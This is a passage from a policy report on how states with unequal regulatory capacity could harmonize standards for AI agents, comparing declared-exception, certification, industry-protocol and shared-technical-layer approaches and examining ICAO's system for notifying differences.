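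The other requirement is a service with an interface that software can read. The ITU's figures cover people and networks, not the number of hotels, clinics and ministries that can take a request from an agent. Businesses have less reason to pay for such an interface when two-thirds of the population is offline. An agent can sometimes use an ordinary website instead, but a protocol can't connect it to a restaurant's bookings if the restaurant keeps them in a notebook.

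### Laboratories, auditors and regulators

The World Bank uses the term "quality infrastructure" for the systems that let people trust a claim of compliance. These are reliable measurement, testing and certification, the writing of standards, and accreditation, which confirms that a laboratory or auditor is competent. Without accreditation, anyone using a certificate for the Nairobi agent has only the signer's reputation to rely on. The state does not have to own the laboratories, since private bodies do most testing and certification worldwide, according to the World Bank.

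Testing agents can be expensive even when each run is cheap. Suppose a laboratory tests an agent in 20 situations, runs each one 600 times to catch rare faults such as the overbooking, and spends $0.50 per run. Testing one version of one agent then costs $6,000, and a regulator that tested 500 agents four times a year would spend $12 million annually. For comparison, *New World Bank funding to support Rwanda's digital ID rollout, CRVS digitization* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that Rwanda approved about $19 million in additional World Bank financing for its digital ID, civil registration and wider digital government systems. A small state would do better to accept another country's test results where it can, and spend its own money on situations that foreign laboratories do not test.

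Companies in low- and middle-income countries also face costs, which the World Bank puts at up to $425,000 per firm for compliance and certification. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such costs can turn a safety standard into a trade barrier that shuts out small firms and firms from the Global South. They want standards to come with free reference software and public infrastructure.

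The computing power for AI is even more concentrated than the expertise. According to a joint statement by two civil society coalitions, published by CIPESA (2026), a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data center capacity. The figure comes from a campaign document and doesn't show where the capacity is located. A regulator can rent enough computing for tests like those above. Ownership matters more to a state that wants to train its own models, or to keep testing a company's agents when that company also supplies the computing.

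To run incident reporting, a state needs a place to send complaints, an agreed definition of an incident and the legal power to demand an agent's logs. It also needs people who can read the logs, and they are scarce even in business. The International Chamber of Commerce writes in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that many organizations struggle to adopt AI standards because they lack awareness, technical expertise or clarity about regulation.

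### Ethiopia and Germany

The gap between two countries can vary from one system to the next, as Ethiopia and Germany show. The rows on internet use, 5G and ISO committees give figures for low-income and high-income countries as groups, so they indicate the scale of the difference but not where either country stands.

| | Ethiopia | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | Federal and regional trade offices register businesses | Local courts keep a register that anyone can search online |
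| Digital identity | Fayda, a national digital ID | National identity card with an online function since 2010 |
| Certificate issuers | Law on electronic signatures since 2018 | Issuers under EU law, with recognition across the EU |
| Internet use, 2026 | 32% (low-income average) | 93% (high-income average) |
| 5G coverage, 2026 | 4% (low-income average) | 86% (high-income average) |
| Accredited auditors for ISO standards | Fewer than 100 | 12,000 |
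| ISO/IEC technical committees joined, 2024 | 3 (low-income median) | 70 (high-income median) |

The auditor figures come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025). Ethiopia has roughly 130 million people and Germany 84 million, so Germany has more than 180 times as many auditors per person. The count includes auditors for every ISO standard, from food safety to information security, and only some of them could assess how a company manages AI.

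Ethiopia is much closer to Germany in its ability to verify people's identities. Eichholtzer says that building Fayda, the national digital ID, into banking, telecom and notary services can cut their transaction times nearly in half. Ethiopia could therefore link agents to verified people long before it could audit the companies that run them, a difference that a single score for the country's capacity would hide.

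Income is not a reliable guide to a country's quality infrastructure either, meaning its systems for testing, measurement and accreditation. Harmes-Liedtke, Ramkissoon and colleagues studied seven countries and found that these systems did not develop linearly as incomes rose. An exception for all low-income countries would cover some that could comply and exclude some middle-income countries that could not.

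### What a state can obtain from abroad

A country can fill many of these gaps with foreign providers, but each arrangement gives someone else a say over its agents.

Registration is the easiest function to obtain. An Ethiopian travel company could enroll its agent with an Estonian registrar, as the Nairobi company does. Estonia's rules would determine what evidence the company must provide and when the registrar must disclose its records. If the registrar raised its fees or stopped serving Ethiopian customers, the company would have to switch registrars, and Ethiopia's government could do little about it.

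A state can also buy the software for its own identity system. Eichholtzer warns that this can leave the state permanently dependent on one supplier, and recommends that governments require open standards so that they can replace the supplier later. Borrowing money to build a system at home, as Rwanda is doing, gives the government more control, although lenders attach conditions too.

Foreign laboratories can test agents, but their tests may miss errors that matter locally. Ethiopia's calendar has thirteen months and runs seven or eight years behind the Gregorian one, and many Ethiopians count the hours from dawn, so seven in the morning is one o'clock. An agent could pass every test in Germany and still book an Ethiopian customer's table for the wrong day and time. To prevent such errors, Ethiopia would need a few specialists to write additional tests and judge the laboratory's results,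 even if it had no laboratory of its own.

The World Bank recommends that countries share quality infrastructure regionally. Several African states could jointly fund one laboratory and choose its tests together. Each state would give up sole control but have a vote on the tests, which it would not have as a customer of a German company.

Legal authority is much harder to obtain from abroad. A foreign laboratory can report that an agent overbooks, but it can't fine the operator, order a bank to hand over records or hear an appeal. Ethiopia could save investigative work by copying another country's list of banned agents, but it would also copy that country's mistakes and any bans it imposed for political or commercial reasons.

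### Who writes the standards

Rich countries do most of the work of writing standards. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* reports a survey of 116 national standards bodies. Those in low-income countries took part in an average of 20 ISO and IEC technical committees and subcommittees in 2024, compared with 228 for those in high-income countries. A few very active bodies raise these averages, and the medians are 3 and 70. The median low-income body sent one delegate to ISO committee meetings that year, compared with 58 for the median high-income body. Only 13 of the 24 low-income members answered the survey, and if they were the more active ones, the real gap is wider.

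Information technology has the most lopsided membership of ISO's 16 sectors. Low-income countries make up 1.4% of the countries on its committees, and high-income countries 85.8%. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the secretariat of the ISO/IEC committee on AI. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members on that committee, which are expected to vote on its drafts, and 16 observers, which may comment. Those totals don't show how many members came from poorer countries, so the figures for information technology are a better indication of those countries' share.

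The IETF has no national members and lets anyone join its discussions, which happen mostly by email, but the World Bank reports that 80% of its 7,831 participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on IETF work, and the IETF estimates that people need 15 to 20 years to feel they have a solid understanding of its processes. A ministry with two network engineers probably cannot spare that much time, though a company with a large standards department can.

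Almost every country belongs to the ITU, which has 194 member states. Its program to close the standardization gap pays for people from developing countries to attend meetings, provides translation and training, and runs regional groups that deal with local issues. These measures remove obstacles, but the World Bank lists them without evidence of how much they have changed who drafts the standards. Nobody in the leadership of the ITU's new group on agent identity comes from a company in a low-income country.

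Wider participation need not slow the work much. The World Bank analyzed every standard ISO had published and found that each additional country on a committee was associated with about three more days of development. At that rate, 30 more countries would add three months to a process that takes over two years. The Bank also found that countries are more likely to adopt standards they helped write. This is only a correlation, since countries tend to join committees whose standards they already intend to use. But an Ethiopian delegate would probably have raised the calendar problem before the draft was finished.

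### Cannot, will not and need not

A state may fail to apply an agent standard because it cannot, does not want to, or has little use for the standard.

Ethiopia has fewer than 100 auditors, so it cannot audit thousands of companies. A government with so few auditors may still want to copy a strict foreign rule into law because doing so looks serious. The World Bank warns that rules beyond a country's capacity lead to uneven enforcement, corruption and markets dominated by a few large firms. It advises countries with limited capacity to adapt international standards to local conditions and move closer to them as their institutions improve.

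Other states could apply a standard but prefer not to. China has the engineers to use MCP and A2A but chose to write its own protocols. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, asked for "interoperability, not uniformity" in its statement to the UN dialogue, *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It also wants countries to keep the freedom to test rules that suit local conditions. A government could accept a common message format on these terms and still reject another country's rules on consent or privacy. It could also use the same argument to protect a registry that earns money by accepting registrations without checks.

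A state with few online services has little use for a protocol that connects agents to them. Eichholtzer makes a similar point about digital wallets, which people will not use if there is nothing worth using them for. But a country can need rules for how agents behave even if it has no agents of its own. For example, a foreign agent could harm the owner of an Ethiopian guesthouse by booking every room and canceling on the day of arrival.

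Low demand can also cause low capacity. The World Bank's *Quality Infrastructure Maturity* describes a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which demand for testing and the supply of testing services depend on each other. If no Ethiopian company asks for an AI audit, nobody trains as an AI auditor. When a foreign bank later insists on a certificate, the companies can't get one locally.

It can be hard to tell whether a state is unable or unwilling to enforce a standard, because governments choose what to spend money on. A state with no AI inspectors may have decided to hire tax collectors instead. Its response to an offer of help gives some evidence of its reasons. If other countries pay for ten inspectors and a laboratory, a government that lacked only the means should start to enforce the standard within a few years. If it takes the money and still brings no cases, lack of capacity becomes a less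 convincing explanation. Even then, the reason may be unclear, because new inspectors can leave for better-paid jobs, and a company with friends in the ministry can block an investigation that the inspectors were able to carry out.

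## Four positions on how to harmonize

Any plan for common agent standards has to deal with states that do not apply them, and it is often unclear whether those states are unable or unwilling to. There are four main positions. The first is to create a single intergovernmental standard with openly declared exceptions. The second is to certify states and restrict trade with those that fail. The third, preferred by the US government and many companies, is to rely on open protocols that spread because people find them useful. The fourth is to leave national laws as they are and standardize only the technical information that crosses borders. Most proponents of these positions were writing about AI in general, so applying their ideas to agents takes some extrapolation.

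### One intergovernmental standard with declared exceptions

Jianyun Huang, a researcher in international law at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose such a body. Huang's argument starts with how quickly AI crosses borders, since a model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds. If every country writes its own rules, Huang argues, developers will move toward the jurisdictions with the weakest ones, multinational companies will face conflicting requirements, and no country's law will cover some harms.

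The organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and monitor compliance. States would first sign a general treaty and then add specific agreements as they reached consensus. Huang chose this order because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which took years to found, often deadlocks when its members' interests differ.

The idea of declared exceptions comes from aviation, where Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires countries to notify ICAO when their practices differ from its standards. Huang credits this duty, rather than sanctions, with the near-universal adoption of those standards. Other governments can see who has departed from a standard and how, and Huang thinks this "peer visibility" sustains a habit of compliance.

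Suppose an agent standard required registries to recheck the owner of every agent each year, and Ethiopia could manage it only every three years. Ethiopia would declare an exception. A restaurant in Shenzhen could then learn that the company registered as an Ethiopian agent's owner might have closed two years ago, and ask for a larger deposit. The standard would stay the same for everyone else. Ethiopia could take part without pretending to comply, and other states would know where it needed help.

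Huang also proposes some of that help. Richer members would pay into a technology transfer fund, and all members would share a pool of computing power. Each state would have equal standing in the organization's main assemblies, which would give poorer countries far more influence than they have on ISO's committees.

But Huang also argues that credible AI regulation may need binding obligations backed by enforcement, and that expert bodies "can recommend but cannot compel". The article does not explain whether a member could declare an exception from a binding rule. If visibility was enough to make states follow ICAO's standards, an AI organization might not need enforcement powers, but if it was not, ICAO is a weaker precedent than Huang suggests.

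The position depends most on states reporting their departures honestly and on others reading the reports, because a government feels little pressure from reports that nobody reads. A ministry that lacks the staff to apply a standard may also lack the staff to work out where it falls short.

### Certified states and limits on trade

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines an organization, modeled partly on ICAO, that would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. It leaves open how to persuade states to take part. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using access to markets as the incentive.

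The proposed International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. It would check whether a state had written the international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also assess results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, does with 11 outcomes. A state with excellent laws but no working regulator would therefore fail. National regulators would still inspect domestic companies, partly to keep the technical secrets of advanced AI away from international staff and rival governments.

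The paper focuses on the most advanced models. States would license companies that train models above a computing threshold, the training and release of those models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Trager and colleagues say the approach could apply more broadly. For agents, a certificate might confirm that a country's registries check who is behind each identifier and that its regulator acts on complaints.

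Three trade rules would give the certificate its force:

1. Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
2. They would also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialized chips, to uncertified states. A certificate would be necessary for these exports but would not guarantee them.
3. In the stronger version of the plan, a state would have to write both bans into its own law to obtain a certificate.

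Governments often fail to punish each other for breaking agreements, because each would rather leave the burden to someone else. The third rule makes punishment the default, so states would have to organize to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow. But in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that the plan could start with a few major players and let their trade policies draw in the rest.

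Under the behavior rule from the first section, each state's enforcement cost it 3 and gave every state a benefit of 2, so a state could gain 1 by relaxing its own enforcement. If a state that relaxed also lost its certificate, and with it trade worth 2, it would end up 1 worse off. The threat of losing the certificate works when the lost trade *t* is larger than *c* − *b*, the cost of enforcement minus the benefit that the state gets from its own enforcement. This assumes that the state is able to enforce the rule, and a state without inspectors would lose the trade whatever it chose.

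Trager and colleagues therefore propose monitoring as a service, in which the organization's staff would inspect companies at a state's request and the state would keep the power to punish them. Ethiopia, for example, could have international inspectors examine a company's agents and bring their findings before an Ethiopian court. It would keep its legal authority without having to pay for its own technical agency. Outside inspection may also be more convincing. The paper quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that a sign saying a building's owner had inspected the elevator might not have "the same credibility" as one from an elevator company.

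As evidence that such systems work, the paper reports that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though it acknowledges that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. It also cites a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous rise in passenger numbers. The fall in accidents is weak evidence for certification, because aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over that period.

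Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to stop at a border than a shipment of chips. The Nairobi agent can reach Shenzhen without going through customs. To exclude agents from an uncertified country, Chinese services would have to know where each agent came from, so the trade rule would need a working identification standard.

Trade law might also limit the bans. The paper assumes that WTO rules apply to AI, which is debatable. It predicts that a ban would pass the WTO's necessity test if it was based on agreed international standards and effectively reduced risk. The test depends partly on whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available, so a ban on every Kenyan booking agent might fail if a larger deposit would protect restaurants just as well.

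Certification depends most on the largest markets taking part. An uncertified state would have much less to fear if it could still trade freely with the United States or China. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the interests of powerful states diverge more over AI than over aviation.

### Open protocols led by industry

US officials and four American AI companies made the case for open protocols on a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House adviser who chaired the panel based the argument on the history of the internet. Several countries and companies built closed networks, some with state subsidies, but none reached the scale of the World Wide Web, which ran on open protocols that the US government had supported and that anyone could use. The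 web gave the rest of the world a platform to build on and made Silicon Valley very rich.

On this view, a developer in Kenya who builds on open agent protocols can sell to American companies and switch AI models at will. Anthropic's representative said that before the company published MCP, developers had to build connections for one supplier's model and rewrite them if they changed suppliers.

These protocols spread through adoption, so nobody has to inspect a government or threaten its trade. The travel company in Nairobi can download the MCP specification whether or not Kenya has passed a law on agents or sent a delegate to a committee. This is a considerable advantage for a country with little capacity.

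Governments have a supporting role. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes plans to hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards, write voluntary guidelines and reduce barriers to protocols that work together. The head of NIST's AI center told the panel that brake lights are the same red in India and the United States because industry agreed on the color with NIST's help. The example is slightly awkward because, although industry may have chosen the color, US safety regulations now require manufacturers to use it.

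The International Chamber of Commerce would welcome that sequence. The ICC wants regulators to cite international, market-driven standards in their rules and, where possible, to accept compliance with them as sufficient. It also wants governments to use these standards in procurement instead of writing their own technical requirements, which it says raise costs for businesses of all sizes and slow the adoption of AI. The ICC acknowledges that standards bodies are often slow, start projects that duplicate existing work, and attract participants who use drafting to advance their own policy or trade interests.

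Industry does not always settle on one standard either. Google and OpenAI have each published a protocol that lets agents shop and pay. OpenAI's representative told the panel he did not know whether the two were competing or cooperating. A small hotel may have to support both protocols or lose customers whose agents use the one it doesn't support.

The industry-led approach assumes that what is good for the companies writing the standards is also good for everyone who has to use them. This is most plausible for communication standards, where all sides want their messages to get through. It is less plausible for standards on agents' behavior, because a company may not want a common test that reveals how often its agent overbooks.

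Buyers could demand such a test. Anthropic's representative compared it to crash ratings, which let customers compare cars using measurements that often come from outside bodies. But someone has to pay for the measurements, and a company may not test for local problems to win a few thousand customers in a poor country. Governments may also distrust the sponsors. NIST describes its initiative as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which gives China a reason to prefer its own protocols.

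### National rules joined by a shared technical layer

Wasi and colleagues argue that laws alone cannot govern AI across borders, and that countries also need a shared technical format for describing its risks. Laws would define what AI may do, and technical standards would define how companies show that they comply. Each AI system would come with a "risk manifest", a machine-readable file that identifies the system and the companies responsible for it, and describes its purpose, training data, known faults, bias and energy use. The file would also list the system's legal classification in each jurisdiction. Countries would agree on the fields in the file but set their own thresholds for compliance.

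The paper's sample manifest describes a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. It lists a disparate impact ratio of 0.87. This ratio compares how often two groups receive a favorable decision, and 1 means equally often. If one country required at least 0.80 and another at least 0.90, the same manifest would show that the system passed in the first and failed in the second, without a new test. A manifest for the Nairobi agent could likewise list that it overbooks once in 200 runs. Kenya might accept that rate while China required no more than one in 1,000.

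Countries also disagree on how to measure fairness. The manifest would require each developer to state which measure it had used, but would not resolve the disagreement. This would help regulators interpret the reported figure, though a developer would still need to run another test if a country required a measure it had not reported.

Wasi and colleagues expect manifests to spread through procurement, as the software bill of materials did. That document, which lists a program's components, became a standard security requirement after a US executive order and later purchasing rules, without any treaty. For lower-risk systems, they suggest letting companies depart from a standard if they explain why. This resembles ICAO's notification duty, but that duty falls on states rather than companies.

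*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives some reason to think that countries could agree on the fields. It finds that almost all of these jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms and draw on the same few international sources. They differ in nearly everything else, including which systems their rules cover. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself, along with a numerical threshold. A manifest could record all these classifications, but each new law would make it longer.

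The shared layer can stay thin only if countries trust what the files contain. A digital signature proves that nobody has changed the figures since the developer signed them, but not that the developer ran a fair test. Wasi and colleagues would have independent auditors repeat the tests, which again requires auditors and laboratories that are in short supply. Their proposal also does not cover agent identifiers or messages. For those, a thin layer would need at least a common way to read foreign identifiers and check the credentials behind them, even if Estonia, Kenya and China each ran registries under their own laws.

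China's official statements on agents only partly fit this position. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology defends separate Chinese protocols, which supports different national rules. But it describes no shared layer to connect Chinese agents with foreign ones, and China's plan to promote its standard abroad suggests that it would rather have other countries adopt the Chinese system.

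Chinese proposals on AI governance more broadly are closer to Huang's. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) calls for a system centered on the United Nations, partly because differences in countries' development and capacity have made cooperation harder. It is not an official Chinese position on agent standards, and it has support from outside China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the program behind it and also worked on the certification proposal with Trager and colleagues.

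### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

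In EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), Guterres also says that countries differ in their ability to address the dangers of AI and that those exposed to it should have a voice in decisions about it. Participants at the summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. That would be hard to reconcile with a single detailed standard.

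A year may be enough. Trager and colleagues point out that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. But the major AI powers are further apart on regulation. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines.

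Ten days later, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In September he had gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. US policy therefore favors industry-led protocols and makes a strong treaty less likely. The policy is an even greater obstacle to certification, which requires large markets to exclude uncertified states.

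### Where the positions disagree

Huang's approach depends on declared exceptions preserving a common standard. One Ethiopian exception is easy to allow for, but if 100 states each declare several, a restaurant may no longer know what any identifier guarantees. Supporters of certification also worry that a state that wants to attract careless companies could file the same notice as a state that cannot afford inspectors.

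Certification audits may help countries build capacity, or they may only measure it. A poor result may persuade a finance ministry to fund inspectors, or persuade donors to send some. But it may also reduce the country's trade, and with it the revenue available to pay inspectors. If audit results mostly reflect national wealth, trade limits will penalize countries more for being poor than for being negligent.

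The positions also differ on whether one identifier system can serve every country. A single system would be simplest for the restaurant, but governments might not accept a registry they do not control, and some could not afford to run their part of it. Supporters of a shared technical layer would settle for several systems that can read one another's identifiers. That arrangement would be enough for a booking, but it might let a banned operator return under an identifier from another country.

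Timing is also in dispute. Supporters of industry-led protocols would generally wait for businesses to see a use for a protocol. An intergovernmental body could instead set a deadline for everyone to adopt it, so that the first users would have others to connect to. However, a communication rule that took effect before the necessary network was in place could leave hotels paying for software they could rarely use.

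Civil aviation has decades of experience with all these problems, but supporters of its approach disagree on why it succeeded. Huang emphasizes the publicity that comes with a declared difference, while Trager and colleagues emphasize the threat of losing access to foreign markets. Even if one of these explanations is right about aviation, it may not hold for agents. An airliner costs tens of millions of dollars and has to land where an official can ground it, whereas an operator can copy an agent in seconds and run it from another country.

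## Whether declared exceptions keep a standard common

Knowing what the Chicago Convention lets a state do and how well states have kept up their declarations helps test Huang's claim that publicity brought states into line with ICAO's standards.

### What the treaty requires

Members promise in Article 37 of the ICAO treaty to make their rules as uniform as practicable. To help them do so, ICAO writes standards on subjects from air traffic control to log books and publishes them in volumes called Annexes.

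The word "practicable" leaves room for states that cannot comply. Under Article 38, a state must notify ICAO immediately if it finds a Standard impracticable to follow, does not bring its own rules into line after ICAO amends one, or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule. ICAO calls the departure a difference. ICAO's Council, a smaller group of states that the members elect, must then immediately inform every other state.

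The state doesn't need anyone's permission or have to show that it is unable to comply. The treaty sets no date by which the difference must end.

Under Article 90, a standard needs the votes of two-thirds of the Council, which then sends it to all member states. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council chooses, unless a majority of member states (97 of 193) register their disapproval. A single government cannot block a standard, but it can file a difference from it, which makes it easier for ICAO to adopt rules without unanimous support.

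In a letter to member states, *Adoption of Amendment 41 to Annex 6 Part II* (2024), ICAO warns that disapproving of an amendment does not count as giving notice of a difference. A state that unsuccessfully opposes an amendment is therefore bound by it unless it separately files a difference.

### What a difference does not excuse

Declaring a difference lets a state keep its own rule, but other states do not have to accept the licenses or certificates it issues under that rule. Under Article 33, states must recognize each other's pilot licenses and certificates of airworthiness only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If Kenya declared that it licensed pilots with fewer medical checks than ICAO requires, India would not have to recognize those licenses. Under Articles 39 and 40, each license would have to list where its holder fell short, and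 the pilot could fly abroad only with the permission of every state whose territory the flight entered.

States cannot choose their own rules over the high seas, where, under Article 12, "the rules in force shall be those established under this Convention". The article covers only the ICAO standards on how aircraft fly and maneuver. On a flight from Nairobi to Mumbai, the crew follows Kenyan rules over Kenya, ICAO's rules over the open ocean and Indian rules over India. Any difference Kenya has filed from the rules of the air stops applying at the edge of its territorial waters. No government has sovereignty beyond that point, and two crews following different national rules there could collide.

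ICAO says that its Standards have "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference. A state that files a difference no longer has to follow that Standard. However, the *Procedures Manual for CAR-11 on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2023) from Oman's Civil Aviation Authority, which adapts ICAO's guidance, warns that a notice does not relieve a state of its obligations under the Convention. The state still has to work toward uniformity, and its pilots and aircraft still have to meet the minimum before other countries must recognize their licences and certificates.

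### One amendment from adoption to application

ICAO (2025) uses Amendment 17 to Annex 14, Volume I, which covers airport design and operation, to show officials how the process works.

| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 March | The Council adopts the amendment |
| 30 March | ICAO sends it to member states |
| 18 July | Disapprovals are due, and the amendment takes effect |
| 3 October | Notices of compliance or differences are due |
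| 3 November | The amendment starts to apply |

An amendment "takes effect" when its text becomes part of the Annex, but states don't have to comply until a later date, when it applies. Between the two dates, a state has to compare the new text with its own law, consult its airports and decide whether to change its rules or file a difference.

Article 38 gives states sixty days from adoption to report that they will not make the change, or to say what they propose to do. For Amendment 17, that period would have ended on 6 May, but ICAO's timetable allowed until October, almost seven months after adoption. Even this is short for a country where new aviation rules have to go through a ministry's lawyers or a parliament. A state that needs a year to change its regulations will depart from the standard on the first day the standard applies, even if the state fully agrees with it, and should file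 a temporary difference.

### What silence means

ICAO gives states a form for replying to an amendment. A government can declare that it has no differences from the amended Standard, or list them with dates and comments. Not returning the form has much the same legal effect as declaring full compliance, because the Standard binds any state that has not notified a difference.

In practice, a state's silence reveals little about whether it follows a standard. Annex 9 contains ICAO's rules on border formalities, such as passport checks. Thaker (2018), who worked on these rules at ICAO, reported in *Implementation of Annex 9* that letters about amendments drew fewer than 50 replies. As a result, ICAO did not know whether many states had put most of the Annex into practice.

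Governments were much more likely to answer a narrow question. In December 2012, ICAO asked states whether all their non-machine-readable passports would expire before a November 2015 deadline. By November 2017, 164 of 191 states had replied, 147 with yes and 17 with no. The comparison is inexact because states had almost five years to reply, but it suggests that many officials will answer a question about one rule when they will not compare a whole amendment with their national law.

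States can also have a reason not to declare an exception. If Kenya declares that its pilot licenses fall short, other countries may refuse them, and Kenya suffers a loss *L*. If it says nothing, it suffers that loss only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability *q*, and it may then also face a penalty *P* for hiding the problem. Silence has the lower expected loss whenever *q*(*L* + *P*) is less than *L*. With a loss of 10 and a one-in-five chance of discovery, declaring has the lower expected loss only if the penalty exceeds 40.

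The Convention attaches no automatic penalty to a missing notice. The Council must report breaches of the treaty to member states, and a state found in default under the dispute procedure can lose its vote, but forgetting to file a notice falls far short of that. A country with honest officials may still report everything, and others have reason to leave out only the differences that other states would hold against them. If they do leave those out, the records will be most complete for harmless differences and least complete for those that affect safety. ICAO's figures do not show whether this happens.

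### Three categories of difference

In April 2011, ICAO invited states to file differences through a website, the Electronic Filing of Differences system, instead of on paper. The system is also the compliance checklist for ICAO's safety audits, so one entry serves both purposes. For each provision, the state indicates whether it complies, whether the provision applies to it, and which category any difference falls into. The examples below come from the Omani manual.

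| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | More exacting than the standard | ICAO requires a flight plan before departure; a state requires it at least 30 minutes before for international flights |
| B | Different in character, or another means of compliance | ICAO requires certain weather forecasts every six hours; a state issues them every three hours by day and once overnight |
| C | Less protective, partly implemented or not implemented | A state labels its restricted airspace as ICAO requires but has not written the requirement into its regulations |

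A stricter local rule counts as a difference because it can surprise a foreign crew as easily as a weaker one. For example, a pilot who files a flight plan 20 minutes before departure has followed ICAO's standard but broken the local rule.

Category C covers a state with no inspectors, a state that rejects the rule, and a state that follows the rule in practice but has not updated its regulations. The category therefore can't show by itself whether a government is unable or unwilling to comply. Each entry has space for remarks, where the state can give its reason and the date by which it plans to comply, and these remarks are often more useful than the category.

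A US filing shows how much depends on the category a state chooses. Since 1 January 2025, an ICAO Standard has required certain aircraft in distress to transmit information automatically, so that the airline can work out their position at least once a minute. It applies to aircraft over 27,000 kilograms that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2024. *ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking*, from the airline trade association IATA, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration filed a category B difference.

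In its filing, the United States said it would track aircraft by radar and by Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which an aircraft regularly broadcasts its identity and satellite-derived position to receivers on the ground and on satellites. The United States promised a position every second within its airspace and every two to eight seconds outside it, far more often than the Standard requires.

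Whether this is another means of compliance depends on the purpose of the rule. Category B is for national practices that achieve the same objective as the ICAO provision. In an ordinary emergency, frequent ADS-B reports would help rescuers at least as much as one report a minute. But ADS-B works only while the aircraft's transmitter is working. ICAO developed distress tracking after the 2014 disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370, whose transponder stopped responding long before the flight ended. If the objective is to find an aircraft whose normal equipment is off, the US practice looks more like category C. IATA, whose members would have to pay for the new equipment, calls ADS-B from satellites an acceptable and robust substitute until airlines can install that equipment.

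Other entries matter to almost nobody. NAV Portugal's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices And Procedures* lists a "more exacting" difference on the candela, the unit of luminous intensity, because a Portuguese decree words the definition differently. The same list also records that some Portuguese weather reports give wind direction in magnetic degrees, which a pilot lining up with a runway would want to know.

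### How complete the record is

ICAO's safety and security audits found that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them, according to the foreword to its *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (Doc 10055, 2019). This is the figure most often used to criticize ICAO's system of notified differences.

The finding predates the manual: according to the foreword, the poor results led ICAO to commission a study, and ICAO's Council reported the study's outcome to the Assembly, the meeting of all member states, in 2013. The Council's paper, *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, is dated 31 July 2013, so the auditors must have collected the evidence before then, and the figure is more than thirteen years old.

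ICAO's more recent figure counts states that have notified differences through the electronic system. By 2024, 188 states had done so, or 97% of the membership. The audits looked instead at whether a state had a reliable way to find its differences. A government that entered ten differences in 2012 and never returned would still be one of the 188. Some early entries may also have taken little work, since ICAO had invited states to confirm information they had already entered for their audits.

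Both figures could be true. If 70% of the 193 members, or about 135 states, still had no effective system, at least 130 of them would have filed something, because only five states had not filed electronically. ICAO has published the manual, run training and improved the website, so the share without an effective system may well have fallen since 2013, but the number of states with an account and some entries does not show by how much.

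The 2013 paper gives several reasons for the poor record. Among the audited states, 52% had no formal training programs for the staff involved. Officials struggled to keep up with frequent amendments, and translation into national languages could change the meaning of a provision. Newer standards stated a result without saying how to achieve it, which left more room for disagreement over whether a state complied. ICAO also recognized that a government worried about health, education and poverty might not make aviation a priority, or make notices of differences a priority within aviation.

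Venezuela's government made a similar diagnosis in *Development of Guidance Material for the Identification and Notification of Differences* (2013). It warned that the published lists of differences might be inaccurate, and blamed a lack of training and practical instructions, arguing that the guidance at the time did not adequately explain how to report a difference correctly.

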